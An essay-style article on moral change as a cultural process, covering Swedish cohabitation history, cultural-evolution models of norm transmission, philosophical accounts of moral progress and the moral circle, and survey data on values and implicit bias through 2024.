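# Moral progress as a cultural process, and whether values could be locked in

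## Moral norms and how cultures pass them on

A moral norm is a society's shared standard for which acts are right, wrong or permitted. People learn these norms from parents, friends, teachers, priests and laws, and do not always pass them on unchanged. Over decades the small changes add up, so acts that one generation condemned seem ordinary to the next. Enlightenment writers such as Condorcet saw such changes as progress, but others have doubted this ever since. Much of the modern work on the subject comes from cultural evolution, a field that studies how beliefs and customs spread through a population by learning, much as biologists study how genes spread by inheritance.

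### Unmarried couples in Sweden

In the mid-1800s, couples in Stockholm began to live together without marrying, which was a scandal at the time. According to *Children of their City* (Lawrence, 2024), a history of the Stockholm working class, the church required a priest to announce every intended marriage to the congregation three times (the "banns"). If the priest suspected that the couple had already had sex, they owed a fine worth a month of a farm labourer's pay. Many workers lived together anyway, in what people called "Stockholm marriages". Karl Otto Pettersson and Alma Carlsson, for example, got engaged in 1887 and married in 1899, after several children and his four-year prison sentence.

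Almost all Swedish couples now move in together without marrying first. *Cohabitation and Marriage Formation in Times of Fertility Decline* (Cantalini, Ohlsson-Wijk and Andersson, 2024) reports survey data from 2007 to 2013 showing that, by age 35, about 90 percent of Swedes had first moved in with a partner while unmarried, and 3 percent had married before their first shared household began.

Three questions about this change are easy to run together. Does it have a direction? Is the direction an improvement? Will it continue?

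The direction of change looks fairly clear from 1850 to the present, but less clear from an earlier starting date. Lundh (2003) explains in *Swedish Marriages* that, in older Swedish custom, a betrothal agreed between two families already had much of the standing of a marriage. A law of 1734 made a Christian wedding the only fully legal way to marry, yet until 1915 the children of betrothed couples had the same inheritance rights as those of married couples. In *A Renewed Social Institution*, Trost (1978) accordingly described cohabitation as the return of an old Nordic tradition. The parallel is loose, since betrothal was a public promise and modern cohabitation requires none, but it shows why a claim that a norm has moved in some direction needs to specify dates.

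People who agree on the facts of this change can still disagree about whether it is an improvement. Trost held that cohabitation had become an institution fully equal to marriage. The American sociologist David Popenoe thought that young Swedes were merely drifting out of their parents' homes and settling with someone. In 1985 he called break-ups among cohabiting couples "one of the most serious problems in Sweden today", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Following Europe's lead?* Better statistics on break-ups would help, but weighing stability against the freedom to leave also requires a standard of what counts as better.

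The trend toward cohabitation in Sweden has little room left to grow. *Cohabitation and Mortality Across the Life Course* reports that 21 percent of Swedish women born in the 1930s began their first union by cohabiting, compared with 93 percent of those born in the 1970s. Trends can also reverse. Cantalini and colleagues show that marriage rates fell from the 1960s into the 1990s, rose through the 2000s, and have fallen again since the early 2010s. A past trend helps predict the future only while its causes persist. Some writers fear that advanced AI could stop changes in norms like these altogether, an outcome they call value lock-in.

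### Norms, values, attitudes and behaviour

Some of the confusion about moral change comes from treating norms, values, attitudes and behaviour as the same thing. A norm belongs to a society. A value is something a person considers important across many situations, such as loyalty or independence. An attitude is a person's judgement for or against one particular thing, and behaviour is what people do.

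Survey researchers usually infer moral norms from people's attitudes. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025), for instance, measures a norm as the average opinion in a society. This is practical because decades of opinion data exist, but it leaves out what people believe others think. If people privately come to accept something they believe their neighbours condemn, the average opinion can change while everyone still acts as though the old standard held.

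Behaviour can change without any change of opinion. Sweden had a large peak in marriages in 1989, probably because the state was about to abolish most widows' pensions for women who were not married by January 1990. Many cohabiting couples married as a result, but nothing suggests that they had come to think worse of cohabitation.

People also break norms that their own class upholds. Margareta Matovic notes in *The Stockholm marriage* (1986) that in the 1860s, when cohabitation was supposedly a habit of the poor, a quarter of the large landowners' daughters who announced their banns already shared an address with their partner. Historians who had only laws and church decrees would miss this because, as Lundh points out, such documents reflect the norms of a period more than its practice.

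The reverse happens too. Swedes came to accept cohabitation without giving up marriage, and around 70 percent still marry before the age of 50. They marry late, at a median age of 35 to 37, more than a decade after first moving in with someone. The value they place on partnership may have changed least of all. Trost found that the stable couple was as popular as ever among people who did not marry, which suggests that Swedes still wanted partnerships but no longer thought they had to begin with marriage.

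### Parents, peers and institutions

Researchers in cultural evolution commonly define culture as "social information transmitted via teaching, learning and imitation", a wording that *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* repeats. They classify transmission by who learns from whom. *COVID-19 vaccination attitudes and uptake* summarises the usual terms, which the population geneticists Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman introduced: vertical transmission is from parents to children, horizontal is between people of about the same age, and oblique is from other adults, such as teachers or leaders, to the young.

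If children copied only their parents, and copied them exactly, norms would change only where some families had more children than others. But parental influence is messier than copying. In focus groups that *The Rise in Divorce and Cohabitation* describes, people whose parents had divorced said they were unlikely to marry and would live with a partner instead. Their parents had married, but the children took from them a lesson about how marriage can end.

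Peers matter because they can make a norm easy or hard to live by within a single neighbourhood. Lawrence describes a maid in Stockholm's Södermalm district who lived for years with a shoemaker after having a child outside marriage. The middle class condemned such arrangements, but Lawrence found no sign that her working-class neighbours held it against her. Horizontal transmission can also be fast, because it doesn't require a new generation to grow up.

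Institutions convey moral norms to many people at once. Before reading the banns, the Swedish priest tested the couple on their catechism. In nineteenth-century Scania, in the far south, he also added epithets to their names that signalled their conduct. If he did not call a bride a "virtuous maid", the whole congregation noticed, and she had reason to worry. The modern Swedish state also conveys norms widely, but it no longer favours marriage. Popenoe reports that official policy has been neutral between marriage and cohabitation since the early 1970s, and few legal differences remain.

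Earlier work cited in *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* (Egozi and Ram, 2024) shows that transmission outside the family can also keep harmful traits in circulation. A custom that leaves its followers with fewer children would tend to die out if only parents passed it on, but it can survive if teachers or friends do.

### Whom and what people copy

People copy norms selectively. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson, who founded much of this theory in the 1980s, distinguished three kinds of bias in copying, which *Context congruence* describes. Learners may respond to how common a norm is, to who holds it, or to the norm itself.

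Conformist bias is a tendency to copy the majority more often than its share of the population would predict. Suppose that 60 percent of adults hold a norm. If young people each copy an adult at random, about 60 percent of them will adopt it, and there is no conformist bias. In Egozi and Ram's illustration of conformity, 80 percent of learners adopt what 60 percent of the people they learn from do. The bias therefore hinders a new norm while it is rare and helps it spread once more than half of people hold it.

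Prestige bias is a tendency to copy people whom others admire. According to the standard explanation, from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Francisco Gil-White, learners often can't tell who is skilled but can easily see who has many followers. Since skilled people tend to attract followers, this is a useful clue. But people who admire someone's skill in one area also tend to trust them in others. They may give a good fisherman's views on growing yams, or on marriage, more weight than those views deserve.

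Content bias is a preference for some ideas because of what they contain. The preferred ideas may be easier to remember, more useful, or easier to accept given what people already believe. *Formalising prestige bias* gives the example of a tennis player who picks larger rackets regardless of who owns them. Cohabitation in Stockholm had this kind of appeal because it was cheaper than marrying, and Strimling and colleagues mention historical work that traces its emergence to the rising cost of getting married.

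Experiments support all three biases, with limits. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review, reports that most participants in laboratory groups conform, but on the whole less than would earn them the most. Participants follow prestige only when it is a reliable sign of success and they cannot observe success directly. They also prefer models whose prestige comes from the relevant field, which suggests that the fisherman's authority over yams is limited. Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, tested prestige and content together. People heard a creation story containing moral, emotional and other kinds of material, told in a high- or low-prestige regional accent, and the accent's prestige had a significant effect. Most tasks of this kind are short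 and carry low stakes, so they are better evidence that the biases exist than of how strongly each one acts on a norm that people care about.

### Selection and drift

A norm can become common because something favours it, or by luck. An invented village shows the difference.

In a village of 100 adults, 50 accept unmarried couples and 50 condemn them. In each generation, 100 newcomers replace the adults, and each newcomer copies one adult picked at random. On average 50 newcomers will be accepting, but chance typically moves the number by about five in either direction. If it comes out at 54, the next generation starts from 54, with no tendency to return to 50. This random change, called drift, continues until the whole village agrees, and it is as likely to end in universal condemnation as in universal acceptance.

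Now suppose that newcomers are 10 percent more likely to copy an accepting adult than a condemning one. The reason doesn't matter; it could be a better argument, a norm that is easier to follow, or a popular song. The expected share of accepting villagers after one generation is 55 / (55 + 50), or about 52.4 percent. The ratio of accepting to condemning villagers grows by a tenth each generation, so the expected share reaches about 72 percent after ten generations and 87 percent after twenty. This is called selection, which doesn't imply that the norm is good, because a norm can spread by being easy to follow or catchy as well as by being right.

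Chance still matters when selection is present. In a village of 100, the five-point swings from chance are larger than the 2.4-point push from selection in any single generation. In a town of 10,000, chance moves the share by only about half a point, so selection has the larger effect. A new norm can easily die out in either place. If only one person holds it, the probability that no newcomer copies it is 37 percent under random copying, and still 33 percent with the 10 percent advantage.

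It is hard to tell drift from selection using one village's history. A hundred villages make it much easier, because drift would send about half of them each way, while this amount of selection would send nearly all of them the same way. Comparisons between countries use the same logic. In Strimling and colleagues' data from 34 countries, the odds of a person accepting cohabitation (the number who accept it divided by the number who don't) rose on average by about 15 percent per decade. That looks more like selection than drift. But countries share films, churches and trading partners, so some of the agreement among them may come from copying one another.

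Prestige complicates the picture. In Egozi and Ram's model the newcomers choose their role models one after another, and the pull of each role model is proportional to

α × (apparent success) + (1 − α) × (number of copiers so far),

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight that newcomers give to success. When α is close to 1, traits that bring success spread, as under natural selection. When α is close to 0, every role model can expect exactly one copier on average, so no trait has an advantage, but in any actual run the early favourites collect more and more followers. Egozi and Ram conclude that success bias acts like selection and that prestige bias acts like drift, and that prestige also speeds the whole process up. The result depends on fame having no connection of its own to the trait. If the people whom a society admires mostly share one moral outlook, copying them will push norms in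 that direction.

### Changing minds and changing generations

A society's average opinion can shift in two ways. Living people can change their minds, which demographers call intracohort change, or older people can die and younger people with other views take their place, which they call cohort replacement. A cohort is everyone born in the same period.

Generational replacement alone can change how widely a practice is accepted. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 adults, 500 accept some practice. Over a decade, the oldest 200 die, of whom 40 accepted it, and 200 young adults join the population, of whom 160 accept it. Acceptance rises from 500 to 620 although nobody has changed their mind. If one in ten of the 340 surviving opponents is also persuaded, the total reaches 654. Replacement then accounts for 120 of the 154 added supporters and persuasion for 34.

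Researchers separate individual attitude change from cohort replacement by following birth cohorts through repeated surveys. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes*, did this for American views of same-sex relationships between 1973 and 2018. They analysed three periods separately because the mix of the two processes can change. Approval of cohabitation among older Americans rose from about 20 percent in 1994 to about 46 percent in 2012, largely through replacement, as more accepting cohorts grew old.

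Replacement does not explain why the young differed from the old. That depends on the channels and biases, and on whatever the young heard from peers and teachers that their parents had not. A shift caused by persuasion can reverse within a few years if people change their minds again, but one caused by replacement keeps moving the average for decades after the debate ends, until the cohorts who disagree have died. Sweden may have followed the slower course. Sören Kindlund, a ministry official, told The Christian Science Monitor in 1985 that the country's moral debate about cohabitation took place in the 1940s and 1950s. The share of Swedish births to unmarried mothers was only 11 percent in 1960 and rose to 55 percent by 2000.

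## What would count as moral progress

Swedes dropped the rule that couples must marry before living together. Whether they were right to do so depends on what makes one norm better than another, and philosophers have proposed several standards for judging this.

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell judge a society against its own past, not an ideal. *Vindicating moral progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021) gives the example of someone who calls equal suffrage progress because it improves on the unequal suffrage of the early twentieth century. That person can still object to the inequalities that remain between men and women.

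### Progress in one respect and progress overall

Most claims about moral progress are local, meaning they concern one practice. They don't imply that the world as a whole has become morally better, because other things may have got worse. Suppose a country stops torturing suspects in the same decades that its farmers move hens from yards into cages. Each change is easy enough to judge separately, but an overall verdict requires weighing the suspects' gain against the hens' loss. Buchanan and Powell think that in some cases there may be no way to weigh such gains and losses against each other.

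Things can also get better without anyone becoming more moral. Homicide rates in Europe have fallen about fiftyfold since 1450. The sociologist Norbert Elias and the psychologist Steven Pinker attribute much of the fall to states that punished violence and markets that rewarded peaceful dealing with strangers. If that is the whole explanation, people killed less out of self-interest. Buchanan and Powell therefore reserve the phrase "moral progress in the robust sense" for improvements that come from, or strengthen, moral reasoning, feeling or motivation. They would still call improvements that people make out of self-interest "moral progress", but not a fall in disease caused by a parasite dying out naturally. The philosopher Federico Bina similarly distinguishes morally desirable change from progress in morality.

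Beliefs and practices can improve separately too. In *The Idea of Moral Progress*, Michele Moody-Adams (1999) describes progress in practice as applying a deeper moral understanding to behaviour or institutions, which suggests that the understanding comes first. In *The dynamics of moral progress*, Julia Hermann (2019) replies that beliefs and practices change together, mainly because the social and economic conditions under which people make moral judgements change. The history of homicide fits Hermann's view better. If Elias and Pinker are right, behaviour improved first, yet many people today refrain from killing strangers because they think it wrong, not just because they fear punishment.

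### Truer beliefs and deeper concepts

On one account, moral progress is like scientific progress in that people's moral beliefs come closer to the truth. Buchanan and Powell attribute roughly this view to the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, because she appears to define moral progress as acquiring true, or at least justified, moral beliefs. The account fits best with moral realism, the disputed view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them.

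Even if moral realism is correct, people would already need to know the moral truths to tell which changes were progress. Buchanan and Powell see little reason to think that the present generation has escaped the kinds of error that misled earlier ones.

Philip Kitcher (2012), in his *Précis of The Ethical Project*, objects that moral change doesn't look like discovery. When Röntgen discovered X-rays, he saw a screen glow. Kitcher finds nothing comparable in the journal of John Woolman, a Quaker campaigner against slavery, who felt uneasy after drawing up a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman. Woolman knew other people did not share his unease, and he became confident that slavery was wrong only after long discussion with them. Kitcher thinks a realist who answers that people discover moral truths through long discussion would still need to explain how discussion gives them access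 to those truths.

Moody-Adams holds that progress in moral belief consists of a deeper understanding of moral concepts that people already have. Her central example is equality. People who apply the concept only among men examine the restriction, find it arbitrary, and realise that equality also covers relations between men and women.

According to Buchanan and Powell, Moody-Adams claims that moral progress never involves new moral concepts. They suggest the concept of sexual harassment as a counterexample, because it allowed victims to say what was wrong with how they had been treated. A defender of Moody-Adams could say that the concept only spells out older ideas about respect and coercion. Buchanan and Powell reply that she gives no test for telling a new concept from a better understanding of an old one. That is a fair complaint, but without such a test they can't show that the concept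 was new, either.

### Solving problems

Kitcher compares ethics to a technology. Early humans could live in small groups only because they were partly altruistic. They sometimes adjusted their own wishes to fit what they saw others wanted, without expecting anything in return. Often they failed to, and fights broke out. Chimpanzees have the same trouble and spend a lot of time making peace. Kitcher thinks humans found a better solution in rules, probably starting with commands to share and not to start violence. In his view, the original function of ethics was to remedy these "altruism failures". He admits that this is an account of how ethics could have begun, since the evidence is too thin to show how it did.

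Moral progress, on this view, means fulfilling the functions of ethics more thoroughly and efficiently. It doesn't require a final goal, just as transport can improve without an ideal vehicle for engineers to aim at. Solutions also create new problems. Cars required paved roads and traffic signals, and rules about sharing eventually led to the division of labour, after which people hoped to develop their talents as well as eat enough.

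Functions can then conflict. Helping the most talented people to flourish may work against the equality that the first rules protected. Kitcher rejects both the strict rule that a change is progress only if no function is served less well and the lax rule that a gain in any function is enough. He leaves the balance to discussion among the people concerned, and accepts that two traditions might both keep progressing forever without agreeing.

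He keeps a notion of moral truth but defines it in terms of progress. A moral claim is true if people adopt the matching rule through a progressive change and the rule would survive every further progressive change. "It is wrong to initiate violence" is probably true in this sense.

Who takes part in the discussion matters a great deal. In *A method for moral progress*, Kitcher (2022) counts exclusion as one of two kinds of problem that moral progress overcomes, and draws on abolition, wider opportunities for women and the growing acceptance of same-sex love. Buchanan and Powell worry more generally about tying progress to morality's function, because people may be wrong about what that function is.

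The German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, who commented on Kitcher's lectures (Justice Everywhere, *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*), also starts from problems but is more interested in how a society responds to them. She sees progress as a learning process. A society's own practices lead it into crises, and a change is progressive if people learn from the crisis and become better able to handle the next one. Regression happens when something blocks this learning, such as when people deny the problem or return to an answer that has already failed. On her view, the same law could be progress in one country and not in another, depending on whether people adopted it by learning from a crisis.

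### Ten types of progress

Buchanan and Powell think that all such definitions leave something out. They begin with changes that seem to be clear examples of progress, such as the spread of the rule of law, and sort them into ten types:

- better compliance with valid moral norms
- better moral concepts
- better understandings of the virtues, as when honour no longer requires men to answer insults with violence
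- better motivation, as when people feel sympathy for those outside their own group
- better moral reasoning, including more consistent use of principles
- proper de-moralization, as when people rightly stop condemning loans at interest
- proper moralization, as when people rightly come to condemn duelling or footbinding
- better understandings of which beings matter morally, and how much
- better understandings of morality itself, such as the recognition that moral rules need reasons
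- better understandings of justice, such as the idea that people owe something to later generations

The list relies on the words "valid", "proper" and "better" without explaining how to apply them. Buchanan and Powell assume a broadly liberal outlook, in which the freedom and welfare of individuals count as justifications and a bare appeal to tradition or religious authority does not. They also call the list provisional, since some types may turn out to be versions of others and some may not be progress at all. The list is useful for checking whether a theory of progress has missed something, but it won't persuade anyone who rejects the liberal starting point.

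### De-moralization

De-moralization occurs when people come to see an act they once thought wrong as morally neutral. Buchanan and Powell call it proper when the old judgement was mistaken, and their examples include premarital sex, interracial marriage and profit-seeking. It can also be badly mistaken, as when many ordinary Germans under Nazi rule came to accept acts against Jews that they would have condemned against anyone else.

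They call moral rules that should be abandoned "surplus moral constraints". These rules limit people through conscience as well as punishment, so repealing a law may not be enough. A gay man who grew up believing that homosexuality is sinful may still deny himself a partner after his country decriminalises it.

Harmful rules can last for several reasons. Sometimes a powerful group benefits from them, or they made sense in older conditions that have since changed. Sometimes a rule benefits nobody, but anyone who stopped following it alone would be worse off. A Chinese family that gave up footbinding on its own would have damaged its daughter's chances of marriage, even if every family would have been better off if they had all stopped together. The copying biases that spread useful customs can also spread harmful ones. For these reasons, Buchanan and Powell deny that a rule's long survival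 is good evidence of its value.

Conservatives answer that a rule may have benefits that nobody notices until it is gone. Buchanan and Powell take this seriously and give an example that is awkward for their own side. Stigma against unmarried mothers is cruel to them, but in a society that gives them no support, it might still make women as a whole better off by discouraging births that would leave mothers in poverty.

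They reject the stronger claim that a society's norms are so tightly connected that changing one may bring down the rest. They argue that if this were true, cultures could never have adapted to their surroundings, because adaptation works by changing one part while leaving most others alone. This shows that some norms can change safely, but not which ones. They recommend trying changes gradually, as when a few jurisdictions legalise same-sex marriage before others do, and they think people judge de-moralization more reliably in hindsight.

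### Four cases

The table compares the accounts by applying them to four changes: the acceptance of premarital sex, the end of legal torture for punishment or interrogation, the growth of factory farming, and the fading of duties to gods and ancestors. Buchanan and Powell discuss some of these cases directly. Most of the other verdicts are inferences from each philosopher's general claims.

| Account | Premarital sex | Legal torture | Factory farming | Gods and ancestors |
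|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truer beliefs | Progress if it was never wrong | Progress if torture is wrong | Decline if animals' suffering matters | Progress if the duties were never real |
| Deeper concepts (Moody-Adams) | No clear verdict | Progress | Decline in practice | No clear verdict |
| Solved problems (Kitcher) | Progress if other arrangements protect mothers and children | Progress, unless public safety suffers | No verdict until people agree that animals count | Mixed |
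| Learning (Jaeggi) | Depends on how it happened | Progress if people learned from its failures | Decline if people avoid facing the problem | Depends on how it happened |
| Ten types (Buchanan and Powell) | Progress | Progress | Decline in practice | Progress for gods, unclear for ancestors |

The truth account never gives a verdict by itself. Someone has to supply a moral theory first, and then the theory does the judging.

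The remaining accounts disagree about whether accepting premarital sex was moral progress. Buchanan and Powell list it among their standard examples of proper de-moralization. On Kitcher's account, the answer depends on what the old rule did. If it protected women from being left alone with a child, dropping it is a clear gain only where contraception, wages or the state now provide that protection. Moody-Adams's definition is hard to apply because people gave up a prohibition, and it is not obvious which concept they understood better afterwards. A supporter of the change might say they learned to separate fidelity from a wedding ceremony, while a critic might say they forgot what commitment involves. Her definition does not settle which of them has the deeper grasp.

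The end of legal torture counts as moral progress on nearly every account, and it also looks like progress in the robust sense because campaigners against cruel punishments appealed to conscience. It is harder to say how far practice followed the law. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Narrowing Circle* describes how judicial torture comes and goes. In parts of northern Europe it was rare under indigenous governments, common under Roman rule, rare again after Rome fell, and common again when centralising states revived Roman law, before they gave it up. Branwen also doubts that what replaced it is always milder. He quotes the writer Adam Gopnik's figure of at least 50,000 men in solitary confinement in the United States on any given day, and a Justice Department estimate that 216,000 people suffered sexual abuse in American detention in 2008. A change in the law is therefore weak evidence about how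 much prisoners suffer, though these figures don't show that abolishing torture was a mistake.

With animals, belief and practice have moved in opposite directions. Parisians in the sixteenth century burned cats as public entertainment, which few people today would defend. Yet farmers now kill tens of billions of land animals a year for food, most of them chickens and many of them raised in crowded sheds. If people already accept that causing needless suffering to animals is wrong, Moody-Adams can call this a decline in practice, and so can Buchanan and Powell. It is harder to call this a decline under Kitcher's theory, which begins with failures of altruism between members of a human group. People can decide to include animals, much as they came to include outsiders, but animals can't argue their own case.

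The decline of religious duties is a mixed case under Kitcher's theory for a different reason. He thinks that fearing and respecting unseen gods and ancestors helped get people in early societies to follow rules. A society that loses those beliefs loses a way to enforce its rules, but it also gets rid of a source of distortion, since people who think a god has already settled a question have less reason to listen to one another.

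### The expanding moral circle

A simpler measure is the size of the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a society considers for their own sake. The nineteenth-century historian W. E. H. Lecky wrote that people's benevolence at first extends only to the family, then to a class, a nation, a group of nations and all humanity, and finally to animals. The philosopher Peter Singer took up the idea in *The Expanding Circle*.

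Buchanan and Powell distinguish two ways for the moral circle to expand. More beings can come to count at all, as when a law bans cruelty to dogs, or more can come to have the highest status, as when women gain equal rights. Both can be very important, but they don't cover every case of moral progress. The acceptance of premarital sex, for example, changed people's view of an act and need not have brought anyone new into the circle.

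Widening the moral circle can also be a mistake. A community that believes a statue has interests, and lets people go hungry to feed it, has widened its circle without improving its morality. Buchanan and Powell grant that wrongly excluding a being often does more harm than wrongly including one, but they conclude that expansion is not in itself progress.

Branwen argues that the modern West has expelled as many beings from the moral circle as it has admitted. Greek and Roman statesmen consulted oracles about public business and gave the gods land, artworks and food. Families kept up the tombs of their dead and held land in trust for them. Today courts set aside the wishes of the dead, and most people can't name their great-grandparents. Painters once used a pigment made from ground-up Egyptian mummies. Branwen argues that historians miss these losses because they count slaves and women as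 additions but don't count gods and ancestors as losses, which makes the circle appear to have grown.

*The moral circle is not a circle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that largely sides with Branwen, raises the obvious objection that people dropped these beings because they came to see the world more accurately. A commenter there presses the point further. Removing a being that does not exist corrects a factual error and takes nothing away from anyone. Branwen himself quotes a version of this argument from C. S. Lewis, who observed that people stopped executing witches because they stopped believing in them. Lewis wrote that a man who stops setting mousetraps because he thinks the mice have gone has not become more humane. By the same reasoning, the end of witch trials was not moral progress to the extent that it happened because people stopped believing in witches.

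The reply works well when people have stopped believing in a god, but less well when they still believe. Branwen notes that atheists are a small minority in almost every country, yet believers rarely let a god's wishes stop a profitable building project. He suspects that their belief has weakened so much that it no longer guides what they do. If so, this is still partly a change in factual belief, but part of it may be that people feel they owe less to the gods they believe in.

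Ancestors are a harder case still, because they certainly existed. People may have stopped leaving food at graves because they no longer think the dead can eat. But whether a dead woman's wishes about her house should bind her grandchildren is a moral question that no discovery about the afterlife can fully answer. The status of human embryos, which Branwen also lists, is a similar moral question.

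The forum commenter's second reply is to count only sentient beings, those that can feel. Gods, graves and ancestors are then excluded, and even sacred animals don't count as losses, because people protected them for reasons that had little to do with the animals' feelings. This makes the circle a more usable measure, but the result depends on the standard chosen, and someone who measured piety over the same centuries would find a decline.

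Even among sentient beings, how much the moral circle has expanded depends on whether we define it by whom people say they care about or by whom they treat well. *The moral circle is not a circle* uses the first definition and concludes that factory farming probably did not shrink the circle in the West, because farm animals were already well outside it. Under the second definition, the growth of factory farming would be one of the largest setbacks on record.

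## What surveys and historical records show about the direction of change

Judging moral change by any of these standards requires a record of what people thought and did. The World Values Survey is the main record of opinions across many countries over time. Its researchers have interviewed national samples of adults since 1981. By 2022 they had finished seven rounds, or waves, and interviewed about 450,000 people in 105 countries.

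### Two scales for comparing societies

*Cultural values and digital gap* describes two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used to summarise the survey answers. The traditional/secular scale measures how much a society values religion, authority, family and homeland. Societies at the traditional end tend to oppose abortion and divorce. The survival/self-expression scale runs from a concern with economic and physical security to a concern with tolerance, personal freedom and having a say in decisions. Societies at the survival end usually also distrust outsiders.

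Welzel later built a narrower index of what he calls emancipative values. It combines answers to 12 questions into a score between 0 and 1. *Effect of emancipative values on life satisfaction across different levels of democracy* lists the index's four parts: a say for citizens in how society is run, control over one's own life, freedom in personal decisions such as abortion, and equal opportunities.

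The review *Cultures and Persons* reports Welzel's finding that emancipative values rose in almost every country sampled, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. *Emancipating Sexuality* adds that the rise continued into the sixth survey wave (2011 to 2014). But many countries joined the survey late, so for one analysis of 49 countries, Welzel filled in missing early scores by extending each country's later trend backwards. This method can't detect a reversal that happened before a country's interviews began.

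### Countries moving apart

Many modernisation theorists expected national values to converge as countries traded more and watched the same films. Jackson and Medvedev (2024) tested this in *Worldwide divergence of values*, using the 40 questions that appeared in every wave of the World Values Survey and answers from 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part more than once. They scaled all answers from 0 to 1, averaged them within each country, and measured how widely the country averages were spread.

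The spread among countries grew on 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most on whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion can be justified, and on whether children should learn obedience. Between the first wave and the last, it widened by 141 percent for homosexuality, 94 percent for prostitution, 61 percent for euthanasia and 42 percent for obedience. Countries tended to diverge more on questions that were more closely related to emancipative values, but a question's relation to secular values made no clear difference.

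Some countries diverged because they moved in opposite directions. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 percent in Pakistan.

Other places moved in the same direction at different speeds. Between 2000 and about 2020, the average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. Welzel's finding that most countries moved in one direction is therefore compatible with growing differences between them.

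The two studies still don't fully agree. On the seven questions with the most divergence, Jackson and Medvedev found rising averages in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but stable ones in Asia and Africa. A continental average can hide change in a place like Hong Kong, which may explain part of the mismatch. Societies can also change greatly in ways the emancipative index does not measure. The share of people in Hong Kong who named responsibility as an important quality in a child rose from 19 to 52 percent in two decades, while in Canada it fell from 53 to 47 percent.

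Neighbouring countries, meanwhile, grew more alike. The association between how close two countries are and how similar their values are rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the seventh (0 means no association). Wealth predicted similarity more strongly than closeness did throughout.

The large percentages could partly reflect new countries joining the survey, since only 11 supplied data for the first wave, against 52 for the last. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the analysis with 33 countries that had data for the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These countries still grew more distinctive between the 1990s and the 2000s, but only by about 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale when averaged across all 40 questions, and no further in the 2010s. The divergence is concentrated in a few questions about sex, family and death.

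### Attitudes towards groups of people

Surveys depend on what people are willing to tell an interviewer. The psychologists Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji have tried to avoid this problem by using data from Project Implicit, a website where volunteers test their attitudes to social groups. For the explicit measure, volunteers state a preference between two groups on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3, where 0 means they like both equally.

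They also take the Implicit Association Test. In the version about body weight, they sort words and pictures as fast as they can, once with thin people paired with good words and fat people with bad ones, and once with the pairs swapped. The score is the difference in average response time between the two rounds, divided by the standard deviation of the response times. A positive score means the person was faster when "thin" went with "good".

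Psychologists disagree about whether the Implicit Association Test measures a lasting attitude of the person taking it, and *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* argues the sceptical side. The objection matters less for averages over millions of people, because random errors in individual scores largely cancel out.

The first *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes* paper (2019) used 4.4 million tests from American volunteers. The fourth extended the data to 7.1 million tests from 2007 to 2020. Explicit bias fell on all six topics, by between 22 percent (age) and 98 percent (race). Implicit bias fell by 65 percent for sexuality, 26 percent for race and 25 percent for skin tone, but hardly changed for age, disability and body weight.

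Explicit bias also declined outside the United States. Kurdi, Charlesworth and Mair (2025) analysed data from 1.4 million volunteers in 33 countries from 2009 to 2019 and found that explicit bias fell on all five topics they studied: age, body weight, sexuality, skin tone and race.

Stereotypes about men and women changed much more slowly. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Charlesworth estimated that, at past rates of change, the implicit association of men with careers and women with family would take at least 134 years to disappear, and the association of men with science and women with the arts 37 years. These estimates assume that the trends will continue, but several of the other trends soon stopped.

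### The reversal after 2020

Charlesworth and Banaji's statistical model, using data up to 2020, predicted that Americans' average explicit bias against gay people would reach zero by the end of 2024. In the working paper *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026) checked the forecasts against data from 2.5 million new American volunteers from 2021 to 2024. They report that bias rose on every topic, including bias against transgender people, for which data collection began in 2020.

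The table gives their average scores. Positive numbers mean a preference for straight, white, light-skinned, young, able-bodied, thin or cisgender people.

| Topic | Explicit 2007 | Explicit 2021 | Explicit 2024 | Implicit 2007 | Implicit 2021 | Implicit 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Race | 0.31 | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
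| Skin tone | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Age | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Disability | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Body weight | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Transgender | no data | 0.41 | 0.48 | no data | 0.12 | 0.13 |

Most of the increases are small compared with the earlier falls. They look much bigger as percentages because the starting values are close to zero. Explicit race bias, for example, rose by 79 percent when the average moved from a very slight preference for Black people to almost no preference.

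The average for sexuality stayed flat, but conservatives and liberals moved further apart. Among conservatives, explicit bias rose from 0.82 to 1.11 in four years, while liberals went from −0.38 to −0.45, a somewhat stronger preference for gay people. Bias against transgender people rose from 1.20 to 1.58 among conservatives and fell from 0.16 to 0.08 among liberals. On race, both groups moved slightly in the same direction.

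Until 2020, young people had generally led the decline in bias, but afterwards their bias scores rose fastest on most topics. The youngest group's explicit score on sexuality rose from −0.17 to −0.01, while the oldest group's rose from 0.24 to 0.27. The youngest group is still more accepting than the oldest, but the gap has narrowed.
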